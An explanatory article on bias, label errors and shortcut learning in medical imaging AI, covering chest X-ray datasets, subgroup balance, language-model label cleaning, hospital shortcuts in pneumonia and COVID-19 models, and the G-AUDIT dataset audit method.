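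The study attributes these gaps largely to underrepresentation. That fits the over-65s in ChestX-ray14, but not in PadChest, where they are a clear majority and still get much worse results than people aged 40 to 64. Women are a slight majority in PadChest and also get worse results than men. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found something similar with vision-language models, which take in both images and text. On PadChest, none of the baseline models scored best on the over-65s, even though they were the largest age group. On MIMIC-CXR, results were almost always best for Black patients, although there were less than half as many of them as White patients. Older people often have several conditions at once, which may make their X-rays harder to read.

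Some of the figures in the table are also based on very few patients. The PadChest subset had 20,817 images, and a tenth of them went into the test set. If the split was even across ages, only about 130 test images showed people under 40. The whole subset had 48 cases of pneumothorax, so about five would have been in the test set. The low AUC for younger PadChest patients is therefore not a reliable estimate, though it is a reason to collect more data.

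### When the mix matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that these results are mixed because the effect of balancing the data depends on the embeddings that the network computes from the images. If men and women with effusion have nearly the same embeddings, what the network learns from the men also works for the women, and the ratio of men to women hardly matters. If their embeddings form separate clusters, the network needs examples of both.

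Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for two classifiers that share the same embeddings but learned from different mixes of patients:

difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

Here ε limits how far apart the two groups' embeddings can be when patients have the same label, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If ε were 0.02 and overall accuracy stayed the same, changing the mix could move a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. In practice, estimates of ε are noisy and tend to be too high in small samples, so the formula often gives only a loose bound, and the experiments are more informative.

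One team built 11 training sets of equal size for each characteristic it studied, such as age or image source, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100%. The age mix made no difference to detecting effusion in MIMIC-CXR. In a skin dataset assembled from several sources, accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had no images from it. The team also adapted two radiology foundation models, which are pretrained on a very large image collection and can be adapted to many tasks. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by X-ray view or imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points.

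This conflicts less with Larrazabal and colleagues' findings than it may seem, because their networks learned about chest X-rays from the unbalanced data alone. Most of the networks in the later study had already been trained on images of both sexes, and only their last layer was retrained. When Alloula and colleagues trained entire networks, the effects of the mix were up to ten times stronger. Balance therefore probably matters most when developers choose the pretraining data, which hospitals can't change when they adapt a finished model.

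Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data from marginalised groups. They also tested only coarse categories, so a model that is insensitive to the share of "non-white" patients might still need more examples from a particular ethnic group.

### Scanners, views and image reconstruction

In a standard chest X-ray, the beam passes through a standing patient from back to front. For a patient in bed, it usually passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. A classifier trained on few bedside images could label a normal heart as enlarged. Detectors, exposure settings and processing software also affect the image, and most public collections don't document them. Many public X-rays also have much lower resolution than the originals, which can hide small nodules.

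*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested whether a network could identify, from the pixels alone, which of four datasets an X-ray came from: CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, MIMIC-CXR or PadChest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the network's overall sensitivity was 98.5%. All the images had the same back-to-front view, so the view can't have revealed the source. A disease classifier can use the same differences between datasets instead of learning what the disease looks like.

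The classifiers also performed worse on datasets they weren't trained on. One trained on PadChest had an AUC of 0.944 on that dataset, 0.814 on ChestX-ray14, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. The drop can't be attributed to the scanners alone, because the patients and labels also differed.

Equipment can also cause unfairness. Drukker and colleagues point out that scanners differ systematically between continents, so a system that works poorly on one type of scanner may work poorly for the people who depend on that type.

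AI reconstruction software turns a noisy measurement, such as a low-dose X-ray or a fast MRI scan, into a cleaner image by filling in detail based on its training data. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (April 2026) that more than 80 devices with US clearance use AI reconstruction. They added simulated noise to *CheXpert* X-rays and to 501 MRI examinations of brain tumours, cleaned the images with three reconstruction methods, and passed the results to diagnostic networks trained on the originals.

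As noise increased, average diagnostic performance (AUC) across 12 chest findings changed by only 1%, even though a standard measure of image quality fell by 9%.

The team then measured fairness as the largest difference between groups in either sensitivity or false alarm rate. On the original images, this gap averaged 5 percentage points for sex, 7 for race and 17 for age. Across all tasks and methods, reconstruction widened the sex gap by a median of 24%, or roughly one percentage point on the average baseline. For the X-rays, the sex gap changed significantly in 8 of 36 combinations of finding and method, and widened in all eight. The age gap changed significantly in 12, but narrowed in eight of those. Chance would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so some of these shifts are probably real. The team found no significant changes for the MRI scans. It also tried two ways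 to correct the bias during reconstruction, with little success.

These effects are modest and come from simulated noise and an AI reader. But some gaps grew by about five percentage points, which would affect many people in a large screening programme. A hospital that upgrades its reconstruction software should therefore recheck its classifier's results by group, since the overall AUC may not show the change.

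### Why size does not cure selection

A larger dataset reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for missing or underrepresented groups. The classifier described earlier detects 85% of effusions in one group of patients and 60% in another. At a clinic where half of the patients with effusion belong to each group, its sensitivity is 72.5%. If the second group supplies only 5% of the effusion cases in the test archive, the measured sensitivity will be about 84%. With 1,000 effusion cases, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. With 100,000, it shrinks to about 0.2 points, but the estimate is still more than 11 points too high for the clinic.

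Pooling datasets helps if it adds new kinds of patient, but often it adds the same patients again. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy et al., 2026) gathered 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and computed a perceptual hash for each scan, a short code that comes out nearly the same for images that look alike. It found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs involving 65,000 scans, roughly one in nine. The true number is probably higher, because hashing misses some copies.

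Duplicates spread because datasets include scans from other datasets. For example, a set of liver scans called LiTS is part of both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and a third dataset, AbdomenAtlas 1.1, includes both of those. A developer who combines them may count the same scans several times, which gives extra weight to the hospitals that supplied LiTS. Copies of one scan can also end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the results. Drukker and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers that stay with each scan across datasets, but many existing datasets have only limited records of where their scans came from.

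Alloula and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on a subset of the data, chosen to suit a particular setting, were better than models trained on the full dataset.

### When a skewed dataset is the right one

A dataset that mirrors the population gives imprecise estimates of how well a classifier works for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients and 10% of its members have the disease. A random sample of 5,000 patients would include about 100 people from the group, about ten of whom have the disease. If the classifier detects eight of ten, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. If the developer instead recruits 1,000 people from the group and the classifier detects 80 of the 100 who have the disease, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

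The developer then has to correct for the skew when reporting overall results, by weighting each group's sensitivity by its real share of patients with the disease. PPV needs a similar correction if the test set has extra disease cases. The effusion classifier whose PPV was about 7% in a screening clinic would reach 89% on a test set where half the patients have an effusion.

Recruiting new patients from a rare group is better for training than repeating the few scans already in the dataset, because copies add no new examples of the disease. A narrow dataset can also be the right choice for a tool with a narrow use. Drukker and colleagues accept training on a single type of scanner if hospitals use the system only with that type.

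Oversampling draws more heavily on people in small groups, who are also the easiest to re-identify. Asking them to take that risk is hard to justify unless the developer then reports how well the system works for them.

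## How scans are labelled and where the labels go wrong

Every scan in a training set needs a label. The cheapest labels come from software that reads old reports, and the most expensive come from biopsies or years of follow-up.

| Source of the label | What the label records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Text mining of reports | What a program finds in the radiologist's text | The program misreads the text, or the text doesn't match the image |
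| One reader | One doctor's judgement of the image | Slips and personal habits |
| A panel of readers | The view on which several doctors settle | Shared blind spots and lost minority opinions |
| Biopsy or follow-up | Tissue under a microscope, or what happened to the patient later | No result for patients whom doctors never tested |

Developers often combine these methods. In PadChest, for example, people checked 27% of the labels by hand.

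A biopsy is the closest thing to an independent check on the image, but doctors usually take one only if they already suspect disease. So a dataset limited to patients with biopsies leaves out most healthy people and any cancer that nobody suspected. Follow-up partly fills this gap, for example by checking whether a woman with a clear mammogram developed cancer within two years. But some patients move away, and a cancer found two years later may not have been visible on the original scan. People with poor access to care are also less likely to get a biopsy or follow-up, so a dataset can wrongly count more of them as healthy.

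### When the program misreads the report

Text-mining programs can miss a negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever, who had an X-ray "to evaluate for pneumonia". The radiologist reported seeing nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia.

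Researchers usually score such programs with F1:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

PPV is the share of the program's positive labels that are correct, and sensitivity is the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 is 1 if both are 100%. If they differ, F1 is closer to the lower one, so a program with a PPV of 100% and a sensitivity of 20% scores only 0.33.

*German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) separately scored each step of a program that labels German chest X-ray reports. F1 for recognising that a report mentions a finding ranged from 0.8 to 0.995, depending on the finding. It fell as low as 0.624 for detecting negation and ranged from 0.353 to 0.725 for detecting uncertainty.

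Even if the program recognises uncertainty correctly, developers have to decide how to handle it. Many users of *CheXpert* count all its uncertain labels as positive or all as negative. A patient whose report reads "cannot exclude pneumonia" is therefore labelled as having pneumonia in one version of the dataset but not in the other. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports no consensus on this, but describes keeping the uncertainty as more faithful to clinical practice.

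The "no finding" label is especially unreliable. The German program assigns it by default when it recognises nothing in the text, so a report it cannot interpret gets the same label as a healthy patient's. For *CheXpert*, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* cites an F1 of 0.76 for "no finding" against radiologists' annotations. If PPV and sensitivity were equal, about a quarter of the "no finding" labels would be wrong, and about a quarter of the cases that should have the label would not get it.

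### When the report doesn't match the image

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, and they don't list everything they can see. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, mentions the classic report that says only "no change compared to previous". This is enough for a doctor who knows the patient, but a program can't extract any findings from it. Radiologists also leave out findings they consider irrelevant to the doctor who ordered the scan. Some diagnoses in a report rest partly on evidence outside the image, such as a fever. One report can also cover several images, so a frontal X-ray may be given a label for something visible only in the side view.

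*VisualCheXbert* (2021) compared the labels radiologists gave the *CheXpert* test set from the reports with those radiologists gave it from the images. For "no finding", the F1 score between the two sets of labels was only 0.381. Radiologists had read the reports themselves, so better text mining alone can't fix this mismatch. The estimate is rough because only 62 of the 500 studies had no finding.

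A program can do somewhat better if developers design it to predict what a radiologist would see in the image rather than what the report mentions. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that a labeller of this kind reached a weighted average F1 of 0.73 across all conditions, compared with 0.55 for the next best labeller. Its F1 for "no finding" was only 0.54.

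Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked 50 random images by eye for each label in ChestX-ray14, using two rules. The "permissive" rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, while the "clinical" rule was closer to normal practice. The table gives the positive predictive value (PPV) of some of the labels, next to the estimates from the dataset's creators, who had tested their text mining on a different dataset.

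| Label | Creators' estimate | Permissive rule | Clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | none | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

Emphysema labels did worst because the labelling program did not distinguish the lung disease from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. In 86% of the cases, the patient had air under the skin and not the lung disease. Pneumothorax labels had a good result overall, but their positive predictive value fell to 60% in patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The dataset's documentation gave an expected accuracy above 90%.

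These figures come from one reader and small samples. If the PPV measured on 50 images is 70%, the true PPV could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. The public images also have far fewer shades of grey than the originals, so the heart often appeared pure white and hid anything behind it.

Oakden-Rayner puts much of the blame on incomplete reports. But omissions in reports explain missing labels better than false labels, and this check of ChestX-ray14 could detect only false labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the labelling programs are more often at fault. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. They accepted 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. When at least one of them rejected a label, the original report usually supported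 the rejection (61 of 71 cases in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert).

The overall acceptance rates probably exaggerate the problem. The study treated the label "lung lesion" as lung cancer, so a correctly labelled benign lesion could count as an error, and this category had some of the lowest scores. But this mismatch doesn't explain the results for pneumonia, where the two radiologists accepted only 35% and 15% of the labels in *CheXpert*.

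A developer who tests a network on labels from the same program that labelled its training data may never notice the program's mistakes, because the network can learn to reproduce them and they are then scored as correct. Oakden-Rayner therefore recommends that anyone who releases a large dataset also release a smaller test set that experts have labelled from the images. That seems a reasonable division of effort, since a network can learn despite some errors in its training labels, but errors in the test labels directly distort the result.

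### What one reader calls normal

MURA is a public dataset of 40,561 X-rays of hands, shoulders and other parts of the arm from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists marked each examination as normal or abnormal while they wrote their reports, so the labels did not have to be text-mined. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 of the examinations without seeing the original labels. The radiologists had marked 92% of fractures and 85% of implanted hardware as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age.

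The likely reason is that nobody had defined "normal". Members of the Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner privately that many of the radiologists took it to mean "normal for age". The dataset doesn't include ages, so outsiders can't check this. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues suspect the problem is general, because radiologists often skip findings that don't matter to the patient's care. This is sensible in a clinic, but a classifier trained on the MURA labels performed worse on joint disease than on abnormalities overall.

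MURA's creators looked for problems only among the abnormal cases. They found joint disease in 35 of the 100 they reviewed, which made the "abnormal" label appear to cover joint disease. A review of 100 normal cases would probably have shown that some of them had it too.

### Random errors and errors in one group

If a labeller misses one effusion in ten among all kinds of patient, the network still trains on nine correctly labelled effusions for every missed one. Such errors do some damage, but they tend to affect everyone. If the labeller misses effusions mainly in one group, which is the annotation shift described earlier, the network can learn to classify the same haze as an effusion in most patients but not in that group.

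Labelling errors can concentrate in one group for many reasons. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) mentions poor scanners in under-resourced hospitals, inexperienced radiologists at a centre that serves one community, prejudice in diagnosis, and language models that misread reports in some languages.

A test can't reveal such errors if its labels contain them too. Suppose 20 patients in a small group have an effusion and their doctors missed six. A classifier that repeats all six mistakes gets a perfect score, while one that finds all 20 effusions appears to raise six false alarms. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* raises this problem in a dispute over whether chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnose some groups.

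Stanley and colleagues measured the effect by adding label errors on purpose. They trained networks to separate dense from non-dense breasts in EMBED, a mammogram dataset from Emory. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour. Radiologists grade it from A to D, and the team counted C and D as dense. They relabelled 30% of the grade C patients in one group at a time as non-dense, because people are most likely to mislabel borderline cases.

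Most of the experiments grouped the images by the maker of the mammography machine. A network could tell the three makers' images apart perfectly, which makes these groups "separable". For comparison, the team also split the images at random into three equal groups, which no network could tell apart.

The team set the threshold twice, once using correct validation labels and once using labels with the same errors as the training set. Each time, it aimed for false alarms on 10% of the non-dense validation images. The table shows sensitivity for the mislabelled group, measured against correct test labels in both cases.

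| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No errors added | Errors in training only | Errors in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Errors in the Fujifilm labels mainly harmed patients scanned on Fujifilm machines. The network learned to give dense breasts lower scores on Fujifilm images, but its scores on images from other machines hardly changed. Correct validation labels helped little because most validation images came from Hologic machines and those images largely determined the threshold.

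Errors in the Hologic training labels led the network to give dense breasts lower scores on all three makers' machines. With correct validation labels, the threshold could be lowered to match, and sensitivity stayed near 90%. With biased validation labels, many correctly flagged dense breasts counted as false alarms, so the threshold had to rise to keep the apparent false alarm rate at 10%. The real false alarm rate for Hologic images was then only 1.2%, and the network missed almost half of the dense breasts in those images. Sensitivity also fell to about 83% for GE and 84% for Fujifilm, although their labels were correct.

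A small, carefully labelled validation set therefore protects well against errors that affect most patients or fall on people at random. It protects much less against errors concentrated in a small group that the network can recognise. This is a concern for racial minorities, because networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays almost perfectly. But Stanley and colleagues tested only groups defined by machine or at random. They used a single error rate, with errors in one direction, and assumed that the original density labels were correct.

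### Choosing what to predict

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the best-known case, which comes from outside imaging, developers trained a widely used algorithm to predict healthcare costs, although it was meant to find patients who needed extra care. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* recounts that Black patients were significantly sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The economist Mullainathan (2021), who worked on the study that exposed this, explains that Black patients use less care than white patients at every level of health, so an algorithm that accurately predicts use will underestimate how sick they are. The choice of what to predict determined who would get help, so it was an ethical decision as much as a technical one.

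Mullainathan also worked with Emma Pierson and others on a 2021 study of knee X-rays. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is based on decades-old research on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

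To find out, the team trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades. They developed it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295 people. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%. The prediction also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%).

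When trained on diverse sets of patients, the network reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the standard grade did, but only 2.3 times as much when trained on a set of the same size without Black patients.

Doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients with severe grades. If they required both severe pain and severe disease, judging disease by the network instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

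One objection to using the network in this way, made in a commentary from the UNC School of Medicine, is that pain also has psychological and social causes, including stress from systemic racism, which a better X-ray score won't address. This is true, and more than half of the racial gap in pain remained unexplained. But the network's only input was the X-ray, and it also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it can't only have been recognising race.

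Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the team offered no causal explanation, and nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. They also discuss the possibility, which they call speculative, that the network is less accurate for white patients. They would still permit such a system if doctors make fair decisions with its help.

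The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The study is good evidence that the standard grade misses something real in the knees of Black patients, but much weaker evidence for letting the network decide who gets an operation.

### When experts disagree

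In the review of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels, the two radiologists disagreed on about 20% of the images. Usually one accepted the label, while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. Oakden-Rayner cites another team that relabelled ChestX-ray14 images by eye. Radiologists scored an F1 of only 0.35 to 0.44 against these new labels, and the original text-mined labels scored lower, at 0.288.

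The simplest way to settle disagreements is a majority vote. MURA's test set of 207 examinations uses the majority vote of three radiologists, and *Deep learning in gonarthrosis classification* describes three orthopaedic surgeons grading knee X-rays the same way. Voting is quick, but the final label doesn't show whether the decision was unanimous or split 2–1. Voting can also discard a correct answer if only one reader notices a subtle fracture.

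In adjudication, the readers discuss the image or a senior colleague decides. The reader who noticed the fracture can point it out to the others. This takes longer, and a confident or senior reader may win the argument without being right.

Developers can also record the readers' disagreement in the label. If two of three readers see an effusion, the label becomes 0.67, and the network learns to give ambiguous images intermediate scores. This preserves the most information, but it requires several readings of every training image, which few developers can afford. For test sets, which are much smaller, developers could publish each reader's label alongside the final one. Users could then check whether a classifier's errors are mostly on images that the experts also disagreed about.

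### Labels written by language models

Large language models are now replacing the older text-mining programs, and researchers also use them to find errors in existing labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 18 abnormalities in each of 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Radiologists reviewed the cases where these labels differed from the dataset's own and found clinically meaningful errors in the dataset. In a separate test on 100 reports, a majority vote of several language models agreed better with radiologists than any single model or the original labels did.

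This method reduces the work of cleaning a large dataset, because radiologists review only the disputed labels. But if GPT-5.4 and the original labeller make the same mistake, nobody reviews that label. The method also can't recover anything the radiologist left out of the report, because it checks labels against that report.

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), language models suggested labels from the radiology reports. For each X-ray, three chest radiologists from a group of 17 checked the suggested labels against the image. At least two of the three fully agreed with the labels for 381 X-rays. The team chose 200 of these for the benchmark, favouring rare findings and images with several findings.

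Experts can work faster when they only have to confirm a suggestion, but they may accept labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, a form of automation bias. Because the benchmark includes only X-rays on which most of the readers agreed with the model, it probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

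## Models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

Correct labels don't guarantee that a network learns to recognise the disease. Training reinforces the use of any feature that reduces the error, whether or not it is related to the disease. If one hospital in the dataset has many pneumonia patients and another has hardly any, the network can reduce its error by learning to tell the hospitals apart. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the dataset but isn't a sign of the disease.

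Shortcuts are often easier to learn than the disease. On an X-ray, the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side looks much the same every time, while pneumonia may be only a faint haze. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) mentions a network that was supposed to infer people's sex from photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara.

Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can't expose the problem. Both hospitals appear in both sets, with the same markers and the same disease rates, so the shortcut works as well in the test as it did in training. A random split can expose overfitting, because a network that has merely memorised its training images does badly on new ones from the same hospital. Keeping all of a patient's images in one set doesn't expose the shortcut, because it comes from the hospital, not the patient.

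### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether networks that read X-rays still work at other hospitals. They believed they were the first to do so. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center (the ChestX-ray14 dataset), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of providers in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai took most of its X-rays at the bedside, from patients too unstable to move. Its labelling program also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

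The team trained three networks and tested each of them on every hospital's held-out images. The table shows the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 within the NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The higher pooled figure must therefore come from pairs of patients at different hospitals, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank most of those pairs correctly.

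About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other X-rays. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. In pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it ranks the pneumonia case higher about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86 from the hospital alone, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues calculated.

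In Indiana, the AUC of the jointly trained network fell to 0.815. This estimate is rough because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases at each site, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% of those in Indiana.

Training on both hospitals' data did no obvious harm to performance in Indiana, where the joint network had the highest AUC of the three networks. The figure of 0.931 was dangerous because it would have led a new hospital to expect far better performance than it would get.

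The hospitals differed in many ways besides prevalence, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of positive cases between the hospitals changed.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
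|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test set. This improvement did not carry over to Indiana, where the network trained on the balanced cohort had the highest AUC, although Indiana had too few cases to rank the five networks reliably. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because differences in labelling or illness between the sites were present in all five cohorts.

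A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal side markers helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This may be because differences in processing or image compression affect the whole picture.

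Training and using a system at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The team later found that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which nobody had noticed until someone looked through the images.

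### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In early 2020, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on X-rays had plenty of old images of other patients but very few of people with the new disease. Many took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the two collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical example. Their positive cases came from 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and their negative cases came from ChestX-ray14. Networks trained on this mixture did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

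The team then trained networks on the Spanish data, in which the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on test images from the same data and badly on the other dataset. The negative cases came from one hospital and the positive cases from several, over different periods, and these differences were apparently enough to create new shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better at new hospitals. Some patients with a positive laboratory test may have had normal lungs, so the team tried counting X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

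*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers up to October 2020 on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT. It found 319, most of which failed a basic check of their methods and documentation. The preprint examined the remaining 61 in detail. The published version examined 62, according to the University of Cambridge, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

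The papers reported accuracies of up to 0.99 for X-rays and AUCs of up to 1.00 for CT. The preprint rated 54 of the 61 at high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often the choice of patients. Several used X-rays of children as the healthy comparison group. Roberts said in Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* that such a model could usefully only tell children from adults, since children were much less likely to have COVID-19.

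Other flaws made the results hard to check. Anyone could contribute images to some of the public datasets, so researchers couldn't be sure that the patients labelled positive had COVID-19. Forty-seven papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen claimed external validation, but one of them used a test dataset that included its training data. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* reports that such "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and containing duplicate images, were a common problem.

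Roberts and colleagues assessed the models as published, so their verdict doesn't show that COVID-19 is invisible on X-rays. Some of the features DeGrave and colleagues found were real changes in the lungs, but a hospital relying on the published accuracies could not have known how much of the performance came from those changes.

### Auditing a dataset with G-AUDIT

Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a model. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a procedure called G-AUDIT. The journal npj Digital Medicine published the paper in 2026. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the type of camera, G-AUDIT measures how much the attribute reveals about the label and how easily a network can read it from the image. An attribute is a serious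 risk only if both are high.

The first measure is called *utility*:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

A is the attribute and Y is the label. H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty in the diagnosis, in bits, before anything else is known. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The difference, MI, is the mutual information between A and Y. It is also the most that the attribute alone could reduce the average cross-entropy, the usual error measure in training, so it directly reflects how strongly training rewards the shortcut.

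Suppose a dataset has 500 skin images from a cancer clinic, half of them malignant, and 500 from a general practice, one in ten of them malignant. Overall, 30% are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropy is 1 bit within the cancer clinic and 0.47 bits within the general practice, an average of 0.73 bits. The utility of knowing which site an image came from is therefore about 0.15 bits. G-AUDIT then corrects for chance and rescales the result, so that 0 means the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 means it fully determines the label.

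These numbers are invented, but ICT&health describes a similar pair of clinics. They used different cameras, and one clinic regularly photographed skin lesions next to a ruler, so a model could predict the diagnosis from the image quality or the ruler instead of the lesion.

The second measure is *detectability*:

detectability = MI(A; Â)

Here Â is a network's prediction of the attribute from the image alone. If most images from the cancer clinic are malignant, a network can guess the clinic by recognising cancer, even if the clinics' images are otherwise identical. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and benign images, so that neither can infer the attribute from the diagnosis.

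In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed why it matters to account for the diagnosis. They invented an attribute that left no trace in the images but was correlated with malignancy, and networks still predicted it well above chance. Once the team accounted for the diagnosis, using the formula MI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y), the attribute's detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

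For a set of images, the audit runs as follows:

1. Developers choose a label and gather the recorded attributes, leaving out images with missing values.
2. They calculate each attribute's utility from the records, which requires no training.
3. They divide the images into several parts, train networks to predict the attribute on all parts but one, and apply them to the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.
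4. They calculate detectability from all the predictions and rank the attributes on both measures.
5. Clinical experts decide which of the high-ranking attributes are legitimate information and which are flaws in the dataset.

Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with each image labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
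|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
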